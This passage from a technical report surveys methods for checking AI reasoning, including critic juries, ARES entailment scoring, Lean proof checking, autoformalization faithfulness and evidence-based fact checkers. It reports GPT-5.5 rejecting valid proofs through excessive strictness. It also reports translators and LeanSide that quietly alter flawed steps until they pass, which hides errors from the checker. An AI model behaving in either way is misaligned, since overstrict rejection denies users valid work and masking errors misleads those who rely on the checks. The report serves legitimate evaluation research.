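The drop between the last two columns, which averaged nine points across 11 models, comes from critics that rejected a bad proof for wrong or incomplete reasons. A verdict-only score therefore overstates how well a critic can identify the faulty step, and the same is probably true of the whole-proof scores on *Hard2Verify*.

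Claude Opus 4.8 still accepts too much, while GPT-5.5 has shifted somewhat toward rejecting too much. GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs in 95 judgments, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, because it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors. Some of those 94 rejections might have been correct under the *Hard2Verify* rules, since its annotators were told to record every error, however minor, whereas the experts in this study separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction or an extra line of justification would fix.

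Training on expert labels helped. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations plus repaired proofs, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. The model scored 82.1 on verdicts for 94 proofs kept out of training, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

### A jury of models

*Reasoning Jury*, a system that Wang and colleagues at Amazon published in August 2026, also combines several readings of the same proof. It works in two phases.

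In the first phase, several models (the jurors) independently read the problem and the numbered steps and list the defects they find. For each defect, a juror must name the steps, quote the faulty claim, explain what is wrong and rate the severity as neutral, minor, major or fatal. The prompt requires jurors to drop any criticism vague enough to apply to a different problem.

In a typical finding, the model's proof about sequences included the false claim that every root of a certain equation, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. The juror tried the simplest case, *r*² + *r* − 2 = 0, which factors as (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2) = 0 and so has −2 as a root. The rest of that part of the proof depended on this claim.

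The second phase turns the lists into one verdict through either consolidation or deliberation. In consolidation, one model rereads the proof, using all the lists as unverified leads, and writes the final list. In deliberation, a moderator model runs a discussion, choosing which juror speaks next and asking that juror to defend or concede a point. The discussion stops when a full round brings no new argument, when everyone agrees, or when the jurors start repeating themselves. A defect survives if a majority endorsed it or if nobody contested it.

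Wang and colleagues show the moderator only the discussion, never the problem or the proof, to keep it from forming its own opinion and steering the discussion by choosing who speaks. This is sensible, but they did not test whether the restriction makes a difference.

Four models each judged the *Hard2Verify* steps alone, using the jury's first-phase prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, with a fourth as moderator, scored 82.3. The margin of error on scores like these is about three points, so the jury was level with GPT-5.4 and clearly above Opus 4.6.

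The jury also cost less than a single pass by Opus 4.6. Checking all 200 proofs cost $12.35 with deliberation, compared with $79.13 for Opus, even though the jury used 7.6 times as many tokens. Consolidation lowered the cost to $6.50 and the score to 80.3. Deliberation is slow, however, because the jurors have to respond one after another.

Most of the improvement seems to come from pooling the jurors' findings, and not much from the discussion:

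| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | Precision | Recall | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 85.0% | 55.3% | 69.3 |
| Steps flagged by a majority | 87.2% | 52.4% | 67.4 |
| Steps flagged by any copy | 80.8% | 74.1% | 80.2 |
| Deliberation | 80.8% | 78.6% | 82.3 |

The copies miss different errors, so flagging a step whenever any copy flags it catches many errors that a majority vote would miss. In an earlier test, Pandit and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b up to 16 times at low effort, took a majority vote on each step and saw no real gain. They concluded that one long run works better than many short ones. They did find large gains from longer thinking, but the repeated runs may have failed to help because of the voting rule.

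Keeping every flag means that false flags accumulate too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on *Hard2Verify* and caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but each added run brought more false flags. On research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, eight pooled runs still missed about 40% of the known errors. Another way to control false flags is to have a second model check each one. *OSVerify*, described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), has one agent propose errors and a separate agent classify each as not real, minor or substantial. The idea is that an error is easier to confirm than to find.

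I would discount the jury's lead over single models somewhat, because of the prompt. Pandit and colleagues measured gpt-oss-120b at 74.6 alone, with a plain prompt and high reasoning effort. With the jury's more demanding prompt, single copies scored between 65 and 69. So part of the jury's 13-point gain only makes up for a drop that the prompt seems to have caused, and the gain over the plain prompt is about eight points. Wang and colleagues found that the prompt had little effect on GPT-5.4, but Opus 4.6 might also have done better with the plain one.

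### Longer and messier traces

The proofs in *Hard2Verify* average about 2,000 tokens and were written to be clear. DeltaBench (He et al., 2025) is closer to the raw reasoning that this report is mostly about. It contains 1,236 long traces from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, in which people have marked the faulty sections. The traces cover mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

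Scores are much lower there. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 61.8, the jury of three gpt-oss-120b copies had 61.5, and Opus 4.6 had 58.4. The jury caught 64% of the faulty sections, but only 17% of its flags were right.

The jury's precision fell to 17% on DeltaBench partly because faults are rarer there. By the published rates, about 11% of DeltaBench sections are faulty, compared with 42% of steps on *Hard2Verify*. This difference alone would have cut the jury's precision from 81% to about 43%, had its error rates stayed the same as on *Hard2Verify*. The rest of the drop came from lower accuracy. The jury wrongly flagged about 40% of the good sections on DeltaBench, compared with about 14% of the good steps on *Hard2Verify*.

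DeltaBench's labels also explain some of the misses. A section counts as faulty if annotators marked it as wrong or not useful. The jurors were prompted to find errors in the reasoning and discouraged from complaining about wordiness, so they would often not flag a section that only wasted space.

How well errors are detected also seems to depend on the subject. Sun and colleagues built a test of 3,595 solutions in science and logic, with the first error marked as in ProcessBench. Both critics and reward models found errors much less reliably there than in mathematics. The reward models tended to overlook errors, while the critics tended to report too many, the opposite of what the weak critics did on *Hard2Verify*. A critic that is too lenient on proofs may therefore not be lenient in other subjects.

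### Right answers with flagged steps

Wang and colleagues also ran a jury on traces that nobody had labelled step by step. Nvidia's nemotron-3-super tried each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number, 64 times. That gave 1,920 traces, of which 80% ended in the right answer. Four other open models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) served as the jury. This table counts a trace as flagged if the jury reported at least one defect above "neutral":

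| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 372 | 12 | 384 |
| Right answer | 505 | 1,031 | 1,536 |
| All traces | 877 | 1,043 | 1,920 |

The jury flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers (97%). It clearly missed the other 12, since something must have gone wrong in each of them. It may not have found the actual error in all 372, because a flag on any step counts here, even if that step is harmless.

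The answer key can't show how many of the 505 flagged traces with right answers are false alarms, because it covers only the last line, and a right answer can follow from faulty steps. The number could be anything from 0 to 505. Counting all of them as false alarms would give a false positive rate of 33%.

The false positive rate could even exceed 33%, because nobody knows how many of the 1,536 traces are sound. If 500 of them had real flaws and the jury missed every one, all 505 flags would be false alarms among 1,036 sound traces, a rate of 49%. This is unlikely, but the data do not rule it out.

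There is some evidence for both explanations. In one trace with a wrong answer, the jury reported a minor defect because the model overstated a claim about consecutive numbers, which it corrected in the next step. Such flags on a right-answer trace would be accurate but of little importance. Across all 1,920 traces, 111 of the 3,384 reported defects were errors that the model had corrected itself. Traces with right answers also had far fewer fatal defects, 0.17 per trace compared with 2.31 for wrong answers. However, the poor precision on DeltaBench suggests that juries raise many false alarms on long working, and these traces are long, at about 154 steps each. At that length, a false positive rate of just 0.26% per step would flag a third of sound traces if the errors were independent.

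Experts would have to read a sample of the 505 traces to separate the two. Wang and colleagues did not do this, and they say the jury's findings are not ground truth.

With that caution, the jury's labels give a rough picture of what goes wrong in such traces. The largest category, with 27% of defects, was long reasoning from a false premise that the model never corrected. This is close to ungrounded speculation, although the category also includes plain mistakes. Loops and wordy repetition made up less than 1%. Another 7.5% were solutions that broke off or stayed incomplete. Some of these may have run out of room because of unbounded expansion, but the label doesn't record the cause.

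A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers another attempt. Wang and colleagues gave nemotron-3-super the jury's comments and had it retry all 877 flagged problems. It corrected 181 of the 372 wrong answers and changed 18 of the 505 right answers to wrong ones, which raised overall accuracy from 80.0% to 88.5%. When the model saw only which steps were flagged, overall accuracy was 86.2%, so the explanations helped somewhat. Wang and colleagues did not test a retry without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

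False alarms matter more if the system withholds every answer whose steps fail the check. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with open models in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*. On the 2025 AIME, checking the steps raised the share of released answers that were right by 46 percentage points, but the system released an answer in only 21% of attempts. They also tested a much simpler method that uses the same number of output tokens to make repeated attempts and releases the answers on which those attempts agree. When each method answered about 35% of the time, 87.6% of the answers released after step checking were right, compared with 82.9% for simple agreement. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8 to +18 points, so checking the steps may not have been any better.

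## ARES and formal proof: testing whether each step follows from its premises

When a critic reads a whole solution, a wrong step can make later steps look justified. The alternative is to judge each step only against premises that have already passed. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which uses a language model to do this. Proof checkers such as Lean do it with fixed rules of logic.

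### Inherited errors

The group explains ARES on the website DebugML with a school algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? If it is *x*, then *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and *x* = 14.

In the faulty version, the model copies 2/5 as 3/5. It then multiplies out wrongly and gets 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 instead of 5*x* = 9*x* − 21. It solves this equation and gets *x* = 5.

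The last step is correct algebra, but it starts from a wrong equation. Step 4 of the chair trace has the same fault because it relies on the false 25%. The paper calls this a propagated error, and counts a step as sound only if it follows from sound premises.

Two simple ways of checking one step at a time have trouble with this. If the checker may use every earlier step as a premise, then *x* = 5 follows from 5*x* = 9*x* − 20 and passes. If it may use only the original problem, it must redo the whole derivation to judge a late step, which gets harder as the trace gets longer. ARES uses the original problem and the earlier steps that seem sound.

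### How ARES scores a step

ARES needs a trace already split into claims. The base claims are the question and any facts supplied with it, and the derived claims are the model's steps.

A language model, called the entailment model, is prompted to rate how likely a claim is to follow from a list of premises. It picks one of seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the software converts these to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The scale allows for everyday inferences that are reasonable but not certain. For example, if Sarah put on running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk at sunset, she is probably going for an evening run.

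Since the earlier steps are uncertain too, ARES goes through the trace many times and randomly varies which claims it keeps. Each run works like this:

1. Put each base claim into a pool of premises with a preset probability (0.95 in the main experiments).
2. Ask the entailment model how likely the first step is, given the pool, and record the number.
3. Add the step to the pool with that probability. Otherwise, leave it out for the rest of the run.
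4. Repeat for each later step, using whatever is now in the pool.

A step's score is the average of its recorded numbers over all the runs.

Suppose the entailment model gives step 1 a probability of 0.9, so about 90% of runs keep it. Step 2 gets 0.95 when step 1 is in the pool and 0.1 when it isn't. The score of step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865.

Now suppose step 1 is bad and scores only 0.1. The inference from step 1 to step 2 is as good as before, but step 2 now scores 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.185. A checker that kept every earlier step would score step 2 at 0.95 in both cases.

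Under this rule, later steps in a long trace score lower if the entailment model gives good inferences values below 1. If it gives every step 0.95 when the previous step is in the pool and 0 otherwise, the tenth step scores about 0.60 and the fiftieth about 0.08, although each inference is equally good. A single threshold for the whole trace could then flag sound steps just because they come late. ARES therefore works best when the entailment model gives good inferences values very close to 1.

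ARES is well suited to detecting ungrounded speculation because it tests whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. In the chair trace, the true but unsupported claim about a single delivery and the invented delivery charge of 192 euros should both score low. But ARES does not help detect loops, because a sentence that repeats an earlier sound sentence follows from it and therefore scores high.

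### What the guarantee covers

To compute a score exactly, ARES would have to average over every combination of kept and dropped claims. With 30 earlier claims there are more than a billion combinations, so ARES estimates the score from a random sample of them.

By the paper's theorem, if a trace has *m* steps, at least ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to put every step's estimated score within ε of its exact score, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of *N* independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2*N*ε²). Summing this bound over *m* steps shows that the probability of any estimate being off by that much is at most 2*m* exp(−2*N*ε²), which is no more than δ for the stated number of runs. With ε and δ both at 0.1, 265 runs are enough for a 10-step trace and 346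 for a 50-step trace.

The "exact score" is what the same entailment model would give if ARES could try every combination. The theorem doesn't connect that score to whether the step is sound. If the entailment model always answered "very likely", every step would score 1, and ARES would miss every error even though its estimates matched the exact scores. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made a similar mistake, often judging that the next claim followed when it didn't. The abstract's phrase "certified statistical guarantees of its soundness" is therefore misleading, although the paper lists dependence on the entailment model as a limitation.

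Detection doesn't need much of the precision the theorem provides, either. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the runs for a 10-step trace from 265 to 17, though a step with an exact score of 0.5 can then come out at 0.9. With that change, the F1 score on DeltaBench, the set of long annotated traces from the last section, fell only from 70.8 to 68.7. The largest drop on any test set was from 64.0 to 59.5. The software also reuses the entailment model's answer whenever the same premises come up again, which reduced the work to between 3% and 31% of what the formula requires.

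### How well ARES finds errors

The ARES researchers used two existing benchmarks and built two more. PRMBench contains mathematical solutions and altered versions with errors, and DeltaBench contains long reasoning traces. ClaimTrees, one of the new sets, contains chains of abstract rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". The researchers delete one rule that the chain needs, which makes the step that uses it and every step after it unsound. CaptainCookRecipes, the other new set, does the same to cooking instructions by removing an ingredient.

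They report macro-F1, which is ordinary F1 calculated once for sound steps and once for faulty steps, then averaged. If half the steps are faulty, a program that gives every step the same verdict scores 33. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, doing the judging:

| Test set | ARES | Whole trace at once | All earlier steps as premises | Base claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
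| PRMBench | 64.0 | 64.3 | 59.6 | 48.4 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 38.1 | 69.9 | 59.4 |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 62.8 | 49.1 | 61.9 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 53.0 | 42.8 | 58.9 |

Four older methods, which compare claims in pairs, scored lower than ARES on every set.

The paper's average of 72.1 covers all four sets, including the two that the researchers designed around inherited errors. On the two existing benchmarks, ARES averages 67.4 and has little or no lead over other methods. It ties with the whole-trace judge on PRMBench, and on DeltaBench it is within the margin of error of the method that keeps every earlier step. The researchers say this is because natural traces contain few inherited errors and annotators don't always mark them. If the labels don't count a step like *x* = 5 as wrong, a detector gets no credit for flagging it.

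Where inherited errors are common, the difference is large and grows with length. This table gives macro-F1 on ClaimTrees, with ARES keeping all the base claims:

| Steps in the chain | ARES | Whole trace at once | All earlier steps as premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 |

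At 50 steps, the method in the last column gives nearly every step the same verdict. One of the shorter chains shows why. The trace derived SG from AZ, although no rule allowed this, and then derived C6 from SG using an existing rule. ARES scored both steps 0. The method that keeps all earlier steps scored the first 0 but the second 1, because "I have SG" was still among its premises when it checked the second.

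When the researchers inserted errors that no later step relied on, ARES lost its advantage, and several simpler methods were also nearly perfect. So the gain comes from handling errors that later steps inherit. But entailment is very easy to judge in ClaimTrees, because it mostly means looking for a matching rule in a list. The score of 90.3 shows that ARES can follow the consequences of an error once the entailment model has spotted it, though spotting the error is the harder part in real mathematics or medicine.

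The results with Qwen3-4B support this. ARES still led on ClaimTrees, with 72.3, but at least one simpler method beat it on each of the other three datasets, and it averaged about 59. The researchers also tried a process reward model as the judge on 10-step ClaimTrees. It scored 59.4 alone and 73.3 inside ARES, but it reached 71.5 just by judging each step against everything before it.

### Proof checkers

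A proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic, rather than with an entailment model that could be wrong. In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference and accepts the proof only if all of them pass. An accepted proof can't contain a step that inherits an error from an earlier one, because the kernel would have rejected the earlier step.

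Lean checks a finished proof mechanically, so the undecidability results from earlier in this report don't apply. Those results concern whether a proof exists, and a search for one may never end. If Lean rejects a proof, only that proof has failed, and the theorem may still be true.

In November 2026, Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20 as about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

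They had to rule out several ways in which a proof can pass without being right:

- The kernel might have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers used here also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.
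- The code might add a convenient assumption. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- The theorem might not be the Riemann hypothesis. Two comparison tools confirmed that it matches the definition already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib well before anyone had a proof.

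All of this applies to the finished proof, not to the reasoning that led to it. Alpöge said that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Those pages could be full of wild guesses and repetition without affecting the result, because Lean doesn't check them. When a complete formal proof is available, checking the trace may be unnecessary except to save computation.

### Whether the formal statement means what was intended

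Lean can't check whether a theorem in its language means the same as a sentence in English. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem from calculus, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1.) One Lean version is false because it leaves out the condition that the set must contain at least one point. Another is trivially true because one can satisfy it by choosing the same point twice. Lean would accept a proof of this second version, even though the proof would have nothing to do with the original theorem.

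This problem was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because there was one short statement, which experts had written in advance and many people could read. Checking a reasoning trace in Lean requires a new formal statement for every step, and a language model usually has to write them.

Such translators tend to fix mistakes in the steps they translate, so the prover may not be checking the original step. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct steps from ProcessBench solutions and had GPT-5.2 make each one invalid with a small change. They then had eight models translate both versions into Lean and ran an automatic prover on the translations. If the prover could prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator had almost certainly changed the step's meaning.

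All four specialised translators did this often. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to correct broken steps on the three harder sets of problems. In one case another translator, Kimina, declared *x* to be a natural number in a step that assumed 3 to the power *x* equals 5. No natural number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable. General models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but still let some broken steps through.

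*LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, had the same problem. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Its translation was therefore less reliable on incorrect steps, which are the ones a detector most needs to catch. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the matrix sizes no longer matched and the Lean code would not compile. The software kept revising the code until it compiled, which removed the student's mistake.

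Automatic checks of the translation are still hard to build. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that a single verdict on a whole statement doesn't show where the meaning has changed. In their benchmark, a checker must match individual phrases with parts of the formal statement, and they found that this is difficult when the meaning depends on context.

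### Reasoning outside mathematics

Most everyday reasoning is never formalized. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists the main obstacles: unclear references, the scope of words like "every", negation, words such as "might" and "must", and background knowledge that the writer leaves out. Another obstacle is that nobody has written a library of shared definitions for invoices, illnesses or court cases comparable to what Mathlib provides for mathematics.

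*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this by inventing the vocabulary as it goes. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and a program called a solver checks whether the formula follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, the model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" does not follow from "Charlie was born in 2005" until the model adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. If the model can't find a suitable premise, the software reports the step as ungrounded.

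They tested this on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trace passed only if every step did:

| Test set | Traces that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. The paper's description of a pass as a strong predictor of a right answer is fair for the rule puzzles, where the question contains everything needed, but for biomedical questions a pass hardly changes the odds of a right answer. Some traces with right answers may deserve to fail, but a detector that fails three quarters of traces is hard to use as an alarm.

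A model that supplies missing premises may also invent support that the trace never had, as critics do when they fill gaps in proofs. *VeriCoT* has a second model review the premises, and on the tax cases that model rated 84% of the common-sense ones acceptable. The solver can guarantee only that the formula follows from the premises it was given.

A failed check often reflects the wording of a step, not its logic. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check while models were still writing. On ProntoQA, a set of simple made-up logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly, yet 64% of its steps failed to verify. On FOLIO, a harder set, *LogicTrack* had the model rewrite failed steps. The share of unverified steps fell from 76% to 28%, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 79.3% to 77.6%. If most of the original failures had been real errors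 that mattered, fixing them should have improved the answers.

Even if the translation into Lean were perfect, Lean could not prove inferences that are good but not conclusive. In the chair trace, it could confirm that 192 is 20% of 960 and reject the claim of 25%. But it could not derive that the extra 192 euros was sales tax, because a delivery charge of the same amount would also fit the arithmetic. The match with the tax rate makes tax much more likely, which ARES could reflect in its score but a proof checker could not. Someone would have to ask the supplier for a full breakdown of the invoice to confirm that it was tax.

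## Scientist QA: checking answers with and without outside evidence

Asking the supplier for a breakdown would bring in evidence from outside the trace. Software can also look things up, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this can help. Its test, Scientist QA, has 2,925 questions, each describing a scientist and offering two names to choose from. It grades final answers, not reasoning traces.

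### Knowing the facts and still answering wrongly

The researchers collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, listing details such as their fields, awards and education. They removed the names and used software to find pairs with very similar profiles. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists, then added a fact that rules out one of them. ChatGPT filtered out faulty questions, and a final proofreading removed 33 more.

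One question describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who held the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The choices are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

In separate conversations, the researchers also asked each model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low thinking effort, answered both questions correctly for 2,233 of the 2,925 pairs. Yet it chose the wrong scientist for 424 of those 2,233, which is 61% of all its wrong choices. Some of the 424 may involve a lucky guess on one fact, but few can involve lucky guesses on both, because a model that guessed at both would get both wrong as often as both right, and Claude got both wrong only 25 times.

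Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to competing associations. Training text repeatedly links special relativity to Einstein, so a description that mentions special relativity makes the model more likely to answer "Einstein", even if it says that the person did *not* formulate the theory. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model follows the association that was more common in training. But one assumption is that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact. They also had no access to the models' training data, so they could not measure how common any association was.

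Their results rule out a simpler explanation, that models just pick the more famous name. Claude at low effort was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous, and 34% of the time otherwise.

More thinking cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 37.2% to 10.6%, but made little difference to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Putting both full profiles in the prompt helped even more. Six of the eight combinations of model and thinking effort then made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

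### Eight detectors on the same answers

Hu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answer the questions, then compared eight detectors on its answers. The last column covers only questions for which Llama had learned both facts.

| Detector | How it works | AUC, all questions | AUC, facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | A small classifier reads Llama's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each token. | 0.657 | 0.671 |
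| Aiersilan-style | A simpler, linear classifier reads hidden states from the middle layers. | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| ICR Probe | A classifier tracks how the hidden states change between layers. | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| SelfCheckGPT | The software samples more answers and checks whether they agree with the first. | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SeSE | The software maps how the meanings of sampled answers relate and measures the disorder. | 0.552 | 0.560 |
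| Semantic entropy | The software groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| MiniCheck, unilateral | A small model estimates whether the scientists' profiles support the answer. | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | The same model makes a contrastive check with the profiles. | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Without outside evidence, the detectors did little better than guessing, partly because models often report high confidence in wrong answers. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, for example, reported an average confidence of about 85 out of 100 for both right and wrong answers.

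Hu and colleagues warn that the gap between 0.657 and 0.987 is not a like-for-like comparison. MiniCheck received the complete profiles after Llama had answered, while the other detectors had only Llama's answers and internal states. Gemini had written the questions to fit those profiles, so the evidence was relevant and nearly complete. A fair comparison would give the profiles to every detector or make MiniCheck find its own sources. The gap therefore shows how much good evidence helps, but it is of little use in judging whether MiniCheck is the better method.

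The two versions of MiniCheck differ by 0.18, so how the checker uses the evidence matters too. Their names suggest that the unilateral version checks only the chosen scientist and the contrastive version compares both candidates. If so, the scores probably differ because the decisive facts are often negative. Witten's profile lists the Fields Medal and other awards but doesn't state that he never won a Nobel Prize, so the profile alone doesn't clearly support the description. The choice is easy when the checker can also see Einstein's profile, which lists the prize. In ordinary use, a checker rarely has two candidates and certainty that one of them is right.

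### How an evidence checker works

Outside a test like this, the checker has to find its own evidence. *FActScore*, a 2023 paper by Min and colleagues, set the usual pattern:

1. A language model splits the text into small claims that can each be checked separately.
2. A search program retrieves passages that bear on each claim. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for example, takes the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia, or searches Google instead.
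3. Another model judges whether the passages support the claim. It may give a label or, like MiniCheck, a probability. The system in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) starts with a single document and searches the web only if the result is uncertain.

**Splitting** seems fairly reliable on ordinary answers. For *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reviewers manually checked 120 split passages. They found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or an unexplained "it", and most were minor. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes larger mistakes, in which claims with several parts passed because the evidence supported only one part.

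Splitting a reasoning trace into claims can also remove the words that mark a guess. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed the claims taken from 20 sentences and rarely found that a cautious finding had become a definite one. But the splitting prompts in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) and *VeriGraph* (2026) tell the model to leave out hedges. A splitter that follows them may turn "Perhaps the supplier charged for delivery" into "The supplier charged for delivery". The checker would then treat the harmless guess in step 6 of the chair trace like the unsupported claim in step 7.

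Retrieval fails if the source is missing. No public web page could show whether the chairs came in a single delivery. There is probably no page showing that 192 is 20% of 960, rather than the 25% given in step 3, so a checker needs a calculator or a solver for such steps. Sometimes the question already contains all the evidence. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind. In one, payroll scans receipts while the toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks whether to give payroll the original or a copy. The right answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Error rates on this set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, and searching the web would probably not have helped much.

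New claims are also hard to check, because sources take time to appear. A checker with an old copy of Wikipedia may find no support for a true report of a recent event, or may even find text that contradicts it. Checking new claims without retrieval is worse. Churchill (2026), in *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination*, describes how Workloft, a company that filters AI news with a language model, flagged a real Anthropic announcement as probably invented. The announcement was about AI agents operating laboratory equipment, and a detail about a quantum computer's laser had sounded made up. Anthropic's page confirmed that the announcement was real.

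Judging can go wrong even with the right passages. *Distill and Align Decomposition* reports that its verifier sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence. For example, a page that was correct in 2023 can make a false claim about 2026 look supported.

### "No support found" and "false"

*EvoTrustRAG* has three labels for a claim. "Supported" means that the retrieved text entails the claim, with the same people or things, values and dates. "Contradicted" means that the text directly supports something incompatible. "Not enough information" means that it does neither. If the chair invoice is the only source, the labels would work like this:

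| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The invoice total is 1,152 euros. | Supported |
| The invoice total is 1,512 euros. | Contradicted |
| The chairs came in a single delivery. | Not enough information |

Published scores often merge the last two labels. *EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as unsupported if any of its claims has either label. *VeriGraph* scores a claim zero whether the evidence is missing, unrelated, contradictory or weak. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims separately, but counts none of them as supported.

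Merging the labels makes sense for detecting ungrounded speculation if the sources include all the evidence the model had, because a claim they don't support is then ungrounded. With an open web search, missing support may only mean that the search failed.

Treating unsupported claims as false can produce a very large number of false alarms. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. It covered 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, a set of tricky factual questions. After Google upgraded to Gemini 3, 91% of its AI answers were correct, but for 56% of the correct ones, the linked pages did not fully back the answer. So of every 100 answers, about 51 were correct but not fully supported, and only 9 were wrong. A detector that flagged every unsupported answer as false would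 be right in at most 15% of its flags. (Oumi used its own AI model as the checker, which can also make mistakes, and Google disputes the study.)

### Checking models' claims against the web

*HalluHard*, a 2026 benchmark, applies this kind of checking to long answers. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. The checker judges each coding response as a whole. In the other three areas, it samples five claims per response, searches the web for evidence on each, and reads the full text of the sources, including PDFs, to see whether they support the claim.

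Reading the full text is important because a real source may not contain what the model attributes to it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of content that the sources did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. A checker that only confirmed that each reference exists would therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

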